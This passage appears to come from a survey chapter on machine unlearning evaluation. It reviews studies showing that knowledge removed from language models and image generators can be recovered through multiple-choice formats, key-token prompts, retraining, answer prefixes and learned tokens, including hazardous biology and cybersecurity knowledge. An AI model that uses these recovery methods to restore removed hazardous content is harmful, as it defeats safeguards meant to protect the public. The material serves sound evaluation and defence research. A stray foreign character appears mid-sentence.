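Gradient ascent on texts about Stephen King makes the token "1947", his birth year, less likely in that context, but does not suppress the token "B". If a multiple-choice question lists 1947 as option B, the model can answer without producing the suppressed token, but it still has to connect King with 1947 to choose the right letter. A correct letter is therefore evidence that the connection survived and that the training mainly suppressed the usual way of expressing it. Spelling out an answer one character at a time is a similar test, because the characters are different tokens from the whole word.

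The multiple-choice figures need adjusting because a model that had forgotten everything would still guess some answers correctly. If every question had four options, guessing would give a probability of 25 per cent, so the largest fall we could expect is from 71 to 25. Gradient ascent achieved about 31 per cent of that fall, and refusal training about 9 per cent. These figures are higher than those in the table, but still well below the results for blanks.

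Recognising an answer is also easier than producing one, and a multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options. This may matter less to a developer who wants to stop a model from volunteering someone's birthplace than to one who wants the information gone.

#### Forgetting compared with general damage

The benchmark also includes facts that the model should keep. Refusal training lowered the probability of correct answers to direct questions about these facts by 48 per cent, nearly as much as the 58 per cent for the targets. The model had partly learned to refuse this kind of question, whoever it was about. Gradient ascent was more selective and lowered the probability for the facts to be kept by 8 per cent.

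Without this comparison, some results would look like successes. In Mistral, negative preference optimisation reduced character-by-character answers about the targets by 80 per cent, by far the largest fall in that format. But it also reduced such answers about other facts by 72 per cent, so most of the apparent forgetting was probably general damage to the model.

### How much of unlearning depends on keywords

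Ye's results concern the words in the answer. Two other studies from 2025 look at the words in the training texts and the question.

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, asked how much text a developer needs to make a model unlearn something. A *coreset* is a small part of a dataset that works about as well as the whole. In one experiment, they tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. They used representation misdirection, which pushes the model's activations on the chosen texts towards a random direction. Training on the standard set of 600 articles lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 65 to 31 per cent, where guessing would give 25. Training on 30 of those articles (5 per cent), chosen at random, lowered it to 28 per cent. The smaller set needed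 20 passes through the data instead of one, so the total amount of training was about the same.

Pal and colleagues suspected that a few technical terms were responsible. They had a language model pick out the terms related to biology, chemistry and disease, deleted all the other words from the articles, and repeated the unlearning on what was left. The keywords alone produced most of the effect of the full sentences. This is experimental evidence, since the researchers changed the training text and measured the result.

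Their other argument is only correlational. A random 5 per cent of the articles contains about 14 per cent of the keywords, and they suggest that this is why so few articles are enough. But articles on one subject repeat each other in many ways, as they also point out, so 30 of them may cover most of the material. Training on the deleted words instead of the keywords would be a useful control.

The experiment also shows a limit of the multiple-choice test. Representation misdirection did very well on it, although the training never suppressed the answer letters either. This is probably because the questions contain the same technical terms as the articles, and reading those terms is enough to disrupt the model's activations. Multiple choice can expose a method that suppresses the words of an answer, but a method that disrupts the model's reading of certain terms is better tested with questions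 that describe the subject without using them.

#### Which words the model relies on

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, examined the words in the question. They removed one token at a time and measured the effect on the answer:

contribution of a token = log-probability of the answer with it − log-probability without it

If removing "Scotland" from the question lowers an answer's probability from 80 to 20 per cent, the词 contribution of "Scotland" is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. The tokens with the largest contributions are the question's *key tokens*. Contribution measures a token's effect on the answer, not the activity of the model's attention heads.

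In one example, a model correctly answered that health workers in Scotland had accepted a 6.5 per cent pay rise, and its key tokens included "rise" and "Scotland". After unlearning, it answered 7 per cent and no longer relied on those words. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison for six unlearning methods and three sets of texts. They counted how often the key tokens stayed similar, separately for answers the model kept and answers it lost.

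They then tried to recover the lost answers by adding a short sentence to the question, instructing the model to focus on certain key tokens. For comparison, they sampled several answers to the unchanged question and checked whether any was right. The table gives averages over the six methods.

| Subject | Similar key tokens, answer kept | Similar key tokens, answer lost | Lost answers recovered by sampling | Lost answers recovered by stressing key tokens |
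|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 70% | 35% | 34% | 51% |
| Harry Potter books | 50% | 28% | 15% | 31% |
| Hazardous biology | 24% | 18% | 31% | 54% |

The first two columns of figures are correlational. Models that had lost an answer relied on different words, but this doesn't show that relying on different words caused the loss. Part of the difference may come from the measurement. After unlearning, the researchers computed the key tokens for whatever answer the model now gave, and a wrong answer would naturally depend on different words from a right one.

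The recovery experiment is better evidence because the right answer returned when the researchers changed the question but not the model, so the information must have been available in some form. But they tried several combinations of key tokens for each question, so some recoveries may be luck, especially on the multiple-choice questions about biology. Stressing irrelevant words equally often would show how many recoveries were luck. The researchers also used the original model to find the key tokens, which an ordinary user of the unlearned model couldn't do.

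### Redirecting the concept instead of the words

If the problem is that unlearning follows the form of the training texts, one solution is to do without them. Ye and colleagues reasoned that a direct question and a multiple-choice question about Stephen King should both activate the model's representation of King. They proposed *rank-one concept redirection*, which edits the model so that this representation leads to someone else's, such as Donald Trump's:

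1. Run the model on five sentences that contain "Stephen King". In the feed-forward block of an early layer, record the internal activation at the last token of the name, and average the results to get k.
2. Run it on sentences that contain "Donald Trump", and calculate how the block's output for King would have to change to match the representation of Trump.
3. Alter the block's weights so that k produces the changed output, while activations from 100,000 Wikipedia entries produce nearly the same output as before.

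In simplified form, the edit does this to an activation x:

new output = old output + (x · k) ÷ (k · k) × (change from King to Trump)

x · k is the dot product, the same calculation that gives a probe's score. The fraction is 1 when x equals k, so the output changes by the full amount, and 0 when x is at right angles to k, so the output doesn't change. If k is (2, 0) and x is (1, 3), the fraction is 2 ÷ 4, so the output changes by half the full amount.

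The edit took 21 seconds and produced fluent answers. When asked for King's first novel, the edited model named *The Art of the Deal*, and it placed King's childhood in Queens, New York. In Llama 3, redirection affected the targets more than any of the four older methods did in every format. It also damaged other facts the least, except in multiple choice, where direct preference optimisation did slightly less damage.

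| Redirection in Llama 3 | Direct question | Blank | Multiple choice | Character by character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall for the target person | 71% | 60% | 25% | 29% |
| Fall for facts to be kept | 3% | 8% | 3% | 2% |

This is an improvement, but the results still depend on format. After the edit, the model gave the right letter in multiple-choice questions a probability of 54 per cent, about twice the chance level for four options. Replacing King with Trump also makes the model state falsehoods about a real person, such as that King was the 45th president. Someone who had asked a developer to remove their personal data might object to this.

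#### The name is still the way in

Ye and colleagues describe their method as acting on the concept, but they find the concept through the person's name. They take the vector k from the position of the name in sentences that contain "Stephen King". If a question refers only to "the author of *Carrie*", the activation in the edited layers may have little similarity to k, and the formula implies that the edit would then do very little. A later layer could still link the phrase to King and retrieve the facts about him.

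The published examples don't rule this out. Ye and colleagues tried role-play and questions with added background, and the edited model kept answering as if King were Trump. But all of these questions contained "King" in some form. A stricter test would identify the person only by a description, or supply the facts and ask for the name.

Other methods also depend on names. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) defines a concept as an entity and the facts in which it is the subject or object. For "Harry Potter", this would exclude a rule of Quidditch that doesn't involve him. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) changes the model's internal representation of an entity, but selects the texts to forget by searching for mentions of that entity. According to the paper, this may miss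 texts that refer to it only implicitly. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) sets the stricter goal that a model should reveal nothing about a person such as Jackie Chan, however the question is phrased.

A name can be a valid starting point for finding the target. Experiments that move a concept from one language to another also start from words, and what they find can work without those words. The edit should still hold when the name is absent.

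*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds a pattern of activation specific to a person or other entity, suppresses the corresponding direction, and then trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate at which adversarial prompts recovered the entity fell from 64 to 20 per cent. Recovery that did not depend on the name fell by 73 to 77 per cent, so the edit affected more than the name. Mahmood and colleagues present this as evidence that the internal representation is weaker, but they don't claim that the deletion is irreversible. Adversarial prompts still succeeded one time in five, and testing with prompts alone can't show how much would return if someone trained the model a little further.

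## Retraining an unlearned model to see what was left

A model that fails every prompt about a subject may have lost the knowledge, or may only have stopped producing it. A *relearning test* looks for remaining knowledge by retraining the model on part of what was unlearned. Suppose a developer unlearns 1,000 historical dates and then retrains the model on 800 of them. If the model can now give the other 200 as well, those dates must still have been in the weights after the unlearning, because the retraining text didn't contain them and nobody could work out one date from another.

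Retraining doesn't show what was left in a model if the retraining text contains the answers to the test questions. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, point out that Lynch and colleagues used the first three Harry Potter novels for retraining. The novels directly answer some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are.

### Removed or only hidden

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal without mentioning prompts at all. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, which is 1948. Imagine a second model with the same training, except that in its world the year was 1949. If unlearning has removed the fact from both models, nobody should be able to tell from the weights which model came from which world. In symbols,

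I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ stands for the weights after training and U for the unlearning. I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing helps in predicting another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining:

1. Collect facts that reveal nothing about each other, such as the years of unrelated events.
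2. Split them at random into an accessible set and a held-out set, and unlearn both.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on the accessible facts and test it on the held-out ones.
4. Retrain the original model in the same way and compare:

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining

If unlearning mostly trained the model not to give a certain kind of answer, retraining it on the accessible facts should also restore its answers about the held-out facts.

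In a hypothetical example, every question has four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent.

| Model | Held-out accuracy before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% |
| Unlearned | 30% | 72% |
| Control that never saw the facts | 25% | 31% |

The recovery rate is 72 ÷ 80, or 90 per cent. The control had nothing to recover, yet its ratio is 31 ÷ 80, or 39 per cent, so a method that removed everything would score about 39 per cent rather than zero. With the control as the baseline, the unlearned model recovered (72 − 31) ÷ (80 − 31), or 84 per cent, of the original model's knowledge.

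### What came back in 2024

Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3 8B on four sets of facts. Three came from *pretraining*, the model's initial training on a very large body of text: the years of major twentieth-century events, exam questions on subjects with little in common, and questions about biology and cybersecurity whose answers could help an attacker. They removed near-duplicates from the biology and cybersecurity questions, which left 785 of 3,260. The fourth set was random birth years for invented people, which the model first had to learn through fine-tuning. Each test used 628 accessible facts and 157 held-out ones.

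They compared three unlearning methods: representation misdirection, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the target facts with ordinary training on other text. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that the result wouldn't depend on one format. They limited the strength of each method so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by no more than 5 per cent.

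For knowledge from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88 per cent. This rate is a plain ratio, so the share of lost knowledge that came back is somewhat lower. The researchers tried six learning rates, measured accuracy after each of six passes through the data, and kept the best result on the held-out facts. Choosing the best result is a reasonable way to imitate a determined attacker, but it raises the figures a little. It may also explain part of the control's score, since 31.2 per cent was the best result for a model on birthdays it had never seen.

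For the birthdays, representation misdirection again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers stayed below 35 per cent. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, the control would score about the same, so these two methods may have removed them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and warn that testing on facts taught this way may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

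This result depended on whether the dataset contained duplicate names. In an earlier draft, a few invented names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers removed them and the finding reversed.

### Names that return although nobody mentions them

Hu and colleagues asked whether retraining an unlearned model on text merely related to a fact can restore that fact. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the Harry Potter novels and discussions of them, then used Eldan and Russinovich's method to unlearn this material. They retrained the model on passages from the books, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger".

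They then asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. The unlearned model had answered "Emily". After 400 steps of retraining it answered "Hermione Granger", and after 1,600 steps "Dolores Umbridge". Further retraining can undo a recovery, so a tester who checks only the final model can miss it.

A second experiment used TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn ten of these authors, retrained it on text that mentioned only one book by each, and asked it for the other titles. In both experiments, the retrained models produced the missing keywords more than 70 per cent of the time after light unlearning, and less often after heavier unlearning.

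Invented authors make it easy to add a control, because they don't appear in an ordinary model's training data. A model trained only on the retraining text never produced a missing title, whereas the unlearned model produced 20 to 40 per cent of them over the same range of steps. The titles must therefore have survived in the unlearned model's weights. It had learned them in fine-tuning, like the birthdays, so fine-tuned facts can also survive unlearning.

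To explore why retraining on related text can restore what a model has unlearned, the researchers trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" occurred repeatedly. They made the model unlearn the lists, then retrained it on the parts that ended at "Anthony". Stronger associations were easier to restore from one half of the pair. After 17 steps, the model followed "Anthony" with "Mark" in every case if the pair had occurred seven times in each list, but in only 23 per cent of cases if it had occurred three times.

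They also varied the retraining text:

| Retraining text | "Anthony Mark" returned |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No retraining | 0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models relearn better from text related to what they forgot. But the Japanese text, which contained the key word, worked no better than gibberish, while the women's names, which didn't contain it, worked twice as well. The women's names presumably looked more like the original lists. Texts can be related by subject or by form, and these results give some support to the idea that similar form matters more.

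### Shared subject or shared sentence structure

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, set out to separate the two. They began with BLUR, a 2025 benchmark that sorted retraining texts by how closely their subject matched the forgotten material. For Harry Potter, the texts were passages about Harry, passages about wizards in general, and lorem ipsum, the meaningless Latin used as filler text. In the BLUR results, models recovered more of the forgotten material when the retraining text was closer to it in subject.

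Two features of BLUR's design could have produced that ranking. The sets of text differed in size and each model trained on its set once, so models with larger sets received more updates. BLUR also measured recovery only at the end of training, although recovery rises and falls during training. Yoon and colleagues trained on every set for the same number of steps and recorded the highest score reached. Most of the advantage of related subjects then disappeared, and the Latin filler restored Harry Potter answers about as well as the passages about Harry did.

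They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sentence into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer sentence)

Changing "Born in Rome" to "Born in Oslo" takes 4 substitutions in 12 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 4/12, or about 0.67. The measure ignores meaning and is crude, since even the Latin filler scored about 0.18 against the test material. Two other measures, based on grammatical roles and sentence trees, ranked the main retraining sets in the same order.

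#### The same author or the same question

The main experiment used TOFU again, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of those authors. Each test question gave details such as a birthplace and date of birth, and the model had to give the author's full name. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors, and another contained questions asking for the full names of different authors.

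| | Other questions about the same authors | The same question about other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Where was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born? | Who is the author born in Taipei on this date? |
| Similarity to the test questions and answers | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Names recovered after 11 steps | 0% | 20% |
| After 23 steps | 0% | 80% |
| After 47 steps | 0% | 70% |

The model recovered the target authors' names only when it was retrained on the same question about other people. Retraining on text about the target authors did not bring the names back, even though that text contains them and states that Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, one of the clues in the test question. The pattern held for three unlearning methods and for a smaller model, but with ten target authors, a single name shifts the result by about ten points.

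Neither kind of retraining produced a single target name in a control model that had learned about the other 190 authors but never about these ten. This again shows that the retraining itself did not supply the names.

#### Supplying the opening words

Yoon and colleagues explain the result by dividing each answer into a template and a keyword. In "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", everything before the name is template, and nearly the same words occur in many of the answers. Unlearning penalises all the words, so the template receives the same push again and again while each name receives it only a few times. They tracked this with a ratio:

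loss ratio = average loss on template words ÷ average loss on keywords

Loss is high when the model gives a word a low probability. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the model was forgetting the sentence faster than the name.

If this is right, the model should produce the name once it is given the sentence leading up to it. The researchers gave the unlearned model the question and the opening of its answer, up to the word "is". Without any retraining, the model gave the correct name about 90 per cent of the time, so the unlearning had mostly blocked its access to the name. This test also takes much less compute than retraining, so a developer should run it first.

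#### Two checks on other material

Perhaps retraining on questions only teaches a damaged model to answer questions again. An experiment with a model that had unlearned Harry Potter does not rule this out. Retraining on passages about Harry barely restored the model's answers to ten trivia questions, even though the passages contained five of the answers. Retraining on similar questions about other fictional worlds, such as one about the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday, restored the answers strongly. But those questions resembled both the unlearned text and the test, so either resemblance could explain the recovery.

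Another experiment separated these two effects. Yoon and colleagues made a model unlearn scientific articles and tested it with questions about one of them, a review of two enzymes. One retraining set imitated the article's sentences but replaced the key terms with nonsense, changing "zinc ion" to "baroque ion", for example. The other imitated the test questions. Retraining on the imitation of the article worked much better and restored almost all of the original performance after about 24 steps, so practice with the question format can't be the main explanation here.

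However, this experiment doesn't fully separate form from subject. The nonsense sentences still named one of the enzymes, ACE, while the imitation questions were about jigsaws and graphite, so part of the recovery may come from the enzyme's name.

However, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that retraining on a few samples relevant to the forgotten material fully restored it, while irrelevant samples did not. Texts on the same subject often share a similar form, so either subject or form could explain this finding. Deeb and Roger's results with exam questions suggest that form matters more, because facts returned after retraining on quite different subjects in the same multiple-choice layout. Form seems to be the stronger influence when the unlearned text is repetitive, as in TOFU. The question is more open for ordinary prose, which has no fixed template.

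#### Paraphrasing before unlearning

As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each target question before unlearning. One version, for example, might mention a writer born in Karachi and then ask for the writer's name. They discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or were too similar to each other, and they left the answers unchanged.

With these varied questions, the loss ratio settled near 1, so the model lost the names along with the sentences. After 50 steps of unlearning, retraining no longer brought back any names. Supplying the opening words recovered 30 per cent of the names at step 25 and none later. The model also reached this point sooner, so unlearning did less damage elsewhere. Its average score on the authors it should remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after ordinary unlearning. Paraphrases from the much smaller Llama 3 8B worked nearly as well.

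The retraining evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers reused the earlier name questions, which no longer resembled the paraphrased ones (similarity had fallen to 0.22). An attacker could write equally varied questions about other authors. The failure of the opening words is better evidence, because that test doesn't depend on the form of any retraining text.

#### Whether a concept survived

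In the TOFU results, retraining on text full of facts about an author did not bring the name back, but practice with a sentence pattern did. These results don't support the idea that retraining on related text reminds a model of a concept it still has. What survived may have been as narrow as a link between a date, a city and a name.

The control still supports the conclusion that the information was in the weights, regardless of why retraining works. To show that a whole concept survived, a tester would also have to ask the retrained model about the author in forms that neither the unlearning nor the retraining had used.

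The dispute also affects which text a tester should use for retraining. A tester who had used only text about the ten authors would have recovered nothing and might have concluded that the unlearning had worked. It is safer to include text that has the same form as the unlearned material.

### Looking for the concept in the weights

Retraining is an indirect way to find out what a model's weights contain. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, examined the weights themselves. They used the fact that a feed-forward block's addition to the residual stream is a weighted sum:

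addition = strength₁ × vector₁ + strength₂ × vector₂ + …

The strengths change with the text, but the vectors are fixed parts of the weights. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 11,008 of them in each of its 32 layers, or 352,256 in all. Comparing a vector with the rows that the model uses to score words shows which tokens the vector makes more likely. For one vector in layer 20, the top tokens include "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".

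Hong and colleagues call these "concept vectors". We call them *trace vectors*, because a concept vector here is a difference between mean activations. They found them as follows:

1. They ranked the vectors in each layer by their average score across the vocabulary and discarded 30 per cent.
2. GPT-4 rated how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector pointed to one specialised subject.
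3. The researchers read the best candidates and kept those with an obvious, specific concept.
4. They added random noise to one vector at a time and kept it if the model's answers changed much more for its own concept than for five others.

This left 285 trace vectors, 105 in Llama 2 and 180 in another open model, OLMo 7B. They cover subjects such as Netflix, UFOs and the Olympic Games.

The researchers then applied standard unlearning methods to each concept and checked whether its trace vector had changed. They compared the vector's top 200 tokens before and after unlearning, dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. They also used BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording that is 1 for identical texts, to compare the model's answers before and after. The table gives results for Llama 2.

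| Method | Top tokens kept | Similarity of answers about the concept | Similarity of answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Representation misdirection | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| MEMIT, which edits stored facts | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Noise added to the trace vector | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

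The first three methods changed the answers a lot but barely changed the trace vectors, which had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the originals. They also changed answers about unrelated concepts nearly as much as answers about the target. Damaging one vector had a smaller effect on the target but hardly affected anything else. MEMIT, an editing method that alters particular layers, gave results in between.

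The direct edit did well partly because the researchers had kept only vectors for which noise had this selective effect. Still, about 81 per cent of the initial candidates in Llama 2 and 74 per cent in OLMo passed the check, so a vector with a clear set of top tokens usually does affect the model's answers about its subject. But similarity of wording is a rough measure, since a model can lose points for phrasing a correct answer differently.

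An unchanged trace vector might be harmless if the model no longer used it, so Hong and colleagues measured how active the vector was for ten concepts while the model answered questions about each one. The average was 2.50 in the original model and 1.42 after unlearning with direct preference optimisation. An automatically generated adversarial prompt raised it to 2.92. When the researchers damaged the vectors for these ten concepts directly, hand-written adversarial prompts recovered almost nothing about the concepts in Llama 2.

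Prompts in less common languages, by contrast, lowered the activity of the trace vectors in all the models, including the original, which suggests that the model partly uses other vectors for the same subject in other languages. The search had started from recognisable words in the top tokens, so it could only find the parts of a concept that promote such words. Hong and colleagues accept that other vectors and the attention blocks may hold more of the concept. They treat a change in the trace vector as a minimum requirement for removal, but not proof of it.

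### When the knowledge doesn't come back

Some unlearning resists retraining, but often because it has ruined the model. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classifies outcomes by whether retraining restores the forgotten material and whether other knowledge collapsed too. The ideal is permanent forgetting that leaves other knowledge intact.

The effects of a single unlearning request were usually reversible. To test the limits of this reversibility, the researchers used gradient ascent to apply a hundred successive requests to Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, targeting scientific abstracts or computer code. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and then retrained the model on the targeted material. Before unlearning, accuracy was 78.9 per cent on this material and 65.5 per cent on the material the model was meant to retain.

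| Learning rate | Forgotten material: unlearned → retrained | Other material: unlearned → retrained | Internal drift before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 10 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 12 |
| 0.00003 | 0% → 2.1% | 0% → 1.8% | 133 |

In the first two rows, the model appears to have lost nearly everything, yet brief retraining restored it. The recovery of the unlearned material is weak evidence that it had been there all along, because the model was retrained on exactly that material. But the other material also recovered even though the retraining text didn't include it, so most of that knowledge must have survived the collapse. In the last row, the model permanently lost both the unlearned material and everything else.

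*Internal drift* measures how far the model's average activations have moved along their two main directions of variation, averaged over the layers. Before any retraining, drift predicted which of the three models would recover, while accuracy could not because it had collapsed in all of them.

A model can also recover answers because retraining repairs general damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy on the target material rose by about 17 points after retraining. Its general accuracy also rose, from 26 to 55 per cent, so the retraining had partly repaired a broken model rather than specifically restoring the target knowledge. A relearning test should therefore measure unrelated knowledge before and after retraining. The paper also reports that the most target knowledge tended to return with the methods that had looked best before retraining.

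Xu and colleagues found one case that came closer to the ideal. They used WAGLE, which concentrates the changes on the most influential weights, then retrained the model on data without the forgotten material.

| Retraining data | Forgotten material: unlearned → retrained | Other material: unlearned → retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the material to be kept | 37.8% → 46.9% | 55.9% → 58.3% |
| Unrelated text | 27.8% → 31.5% | 51.4% → 53.5% |

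They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and they are right to include "seemingly". Other knowledge had fallen by 10 to 14 points, a substantial loss. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forgotten material had been enough to restore performance, but the retraining in this test used none of it. The internal drift on the forgotten material was about 12 in the first row, the same as in a model that recovered completely when retrained on that material. Drift therefore predicts recovery only for a fixed kind and amount of retraining.

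### After a failed relearning test

If retraining doesn't bring the knowledge back, the knowledge may be gone, or the retraining may have been the wrong kind. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) gives an example from a small controlled setting, in which an edit suppressed a secret that a model had memorised. During fifty steps of training that didn't include the secret, its probability stayed below 0.3 per cent, as one would expect if it had been removed. But a probe on the activations still detected the secret perfectly, and one step of training on the secret brought it back.

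Relearning speed is hard to interpret by itself, because a model may quickly learn a short secret it has never seen. Deeb and Roger make this objection to all tests that count steps or retrain on the target facts. It also applies to *BLADE* (2026), which reports that its own unlearning method and a competing one both become less effective after one pass of training on the forgotten material. That result matters to a developer worried about attackers who already have the text, but it is weaker evidence about whether the weights still held the facts.

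Relearning tests can also miss knowledge because of how the unlearning method hides it. Retraining on some facts can recover others if one change to the model suppressed them together. Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network. The test also needs facts that are independent of each other, which rules out skills such as programming. A broad concept like bribery has the same problem, since most of a model's knowledge about bribes follows from its knowledge about money and power.

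Testers can learn more from a failed test by trying the same retraining on a model known to hide its knowledge. Deeb and Roger built such a model by teaching it invented birthdays, updating only the first half of its layers. They then trained it to unlearn some of the birthdays, updating only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the early layers. The model also had to keep answering questions about other birthdays, so it had to hide particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35 per cent, and retraining quickly raised it to 83 per cent. If a tester's retraining can't recover facts from a model like this one, its failure on a newly unlearned model is very weak evidence that the facts are gone.

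## Erasing a named concept from an image generator and looking for what remains

A relearning test changes the weights of the model it examines, so the tester has to show that the model's answer did not come from the retraining. A tester can examine an edited image generator without changing its weights, by giving it a synonym, a description or part of a picture. If the erased concept appears, the edit blocked only some of the ways to reach it. Most of the tests below used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open generator from 2022, so the exact rates may not hold for newer models.

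### How a prompt guides the picture

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes how Stable Diffusion works. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings. The generator starts from random noise and removes some of it at every step, using a network that predicts the noise. *Cross-attention* layers in that network bring in the embeddings, so the prompt can influence every step.

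At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The generator then exaggerates the difference between them:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + α × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

where α is greater than 1. Suppose that a prediction is a single number, which is 2 without a prompt and 3 with "a painting by Van Gogh". If α is 7, the guided prediction is 2 + 7 × 1 = 9. The name affects the picture only through that difference of 1.

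Many erasure methods work by changing the difference. They train the network to respond to "Van Gogh" as the original network would respond to a replacement, such as "artist" or an empty prompt. With an empty prompt as the replacement, the prediction for "Van Gogh" becomes 2, the difference becomes zero, and the name no longer has any effect. *Erased Stable Diffusion* (ESD) goes further and trains the network towards

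new prediction = prediction without prompt − η × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

If η is 1, the new prediction is 2 − 1 = 1, and the guided prediction becomes 2 + 7 × (1 − 2) = −5. The name now pushes the picture away from Van Gogh's style. But the training used only that name's embedding, so another input might still produce the old prediction of 3.

The choice of replacement greatly affects both how well a concept is erased and how much other concepts are damaged. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) erased the same objects with seven kinds of replacement and generated 500 pictures of each of 25 objects. Redirecting a name to its own synonym, such as "garbage truck" to "waste collection vehicle", damaged other objects least but was also the least effective at erasing the target, as we would expect if both names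 lead to much the same content in the model. Among the replacements that did erase the target, a close relative, such as one breed of spaniel for another, preserved other objects best. With every kind of replacement, the damage fell mainly on closely related objects.

### Avoiding a concept or making it unlikely

An edited generator that draws a field when asked for a church may have lost the ability to draw churches, or it may only respond differently to the word. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call these possibilities *destruction-based removal* and *guidance-based avoidance*. Removal makes pictures of churches unlikely whatever the input, while a model that has only learned avoidance draws something else in response to the word "church" but can still draw a church if guided to it in another way.

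Lu and colleagues compared seven erasure methods on ten objects, including a church, a parachute and a French horn, and on the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol:

- **UCE** (Unified Concept Editing) calculates new cross-attention weights directly, without gradual training.
- **ESD-x** trains only the cross-attention layers, and **ESD-u** trains the denoising network more broadly.
- **RECE** repeatedly looks for embeddings that would bring the concept back and removes them.
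- **STEREO** searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.
- **The task vector method** trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.
- **Gradient ascent** trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely.

They asked each edited model for the erased concept first by name and then with a *learned token*, a neologism trained on pictures of the concept. The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the erased object, and how often it recognised other objects the model was supposed to keep. These rates cover only the ten objects. For comparison, the classifier recognised 78 per cent of the unedited model's pictures.

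| Method | Erased object, named | Erased object, learned token | Unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All seven methods would look nearly perfect in a test that used only the names. With the learned token, the model edited with UCE generated the erased objects almost as reliably as objects that had not been erased, so the edit had mostly changed how the model responded to the name.

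In the table, the four methods that kept unrelated objects above 70 per cent all allowed substantial recovery, and the three that prevented recovery did much more damage to unrelated objects. Making a concept unlikely under any input requires changing how the network draws, which can also affect other things that use many of the same shapes and textures. Avoidance can change only the response to a name, without changing how the network draws.

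General damage can't explain the whole result for gradient ascent. That model still drew unrelated objects recognisably about half the time, so if damage were the only obstacle, the learned token should have recovered far more than 0.6 per cent. The comparison used each method at a single setting, so part of the trade-off may come from how strongly each method was applied. A weaker version of gradient ascent might do less damage and allow more recovery.

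#### Whether the token teaches the concept again

A learned token, like a neologism in a language model, might supply information that the model no longer had. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* and found that learned tokens worked much worse for film characters that were rare in or absent from the training data, and for a digit left out of a small model's training.

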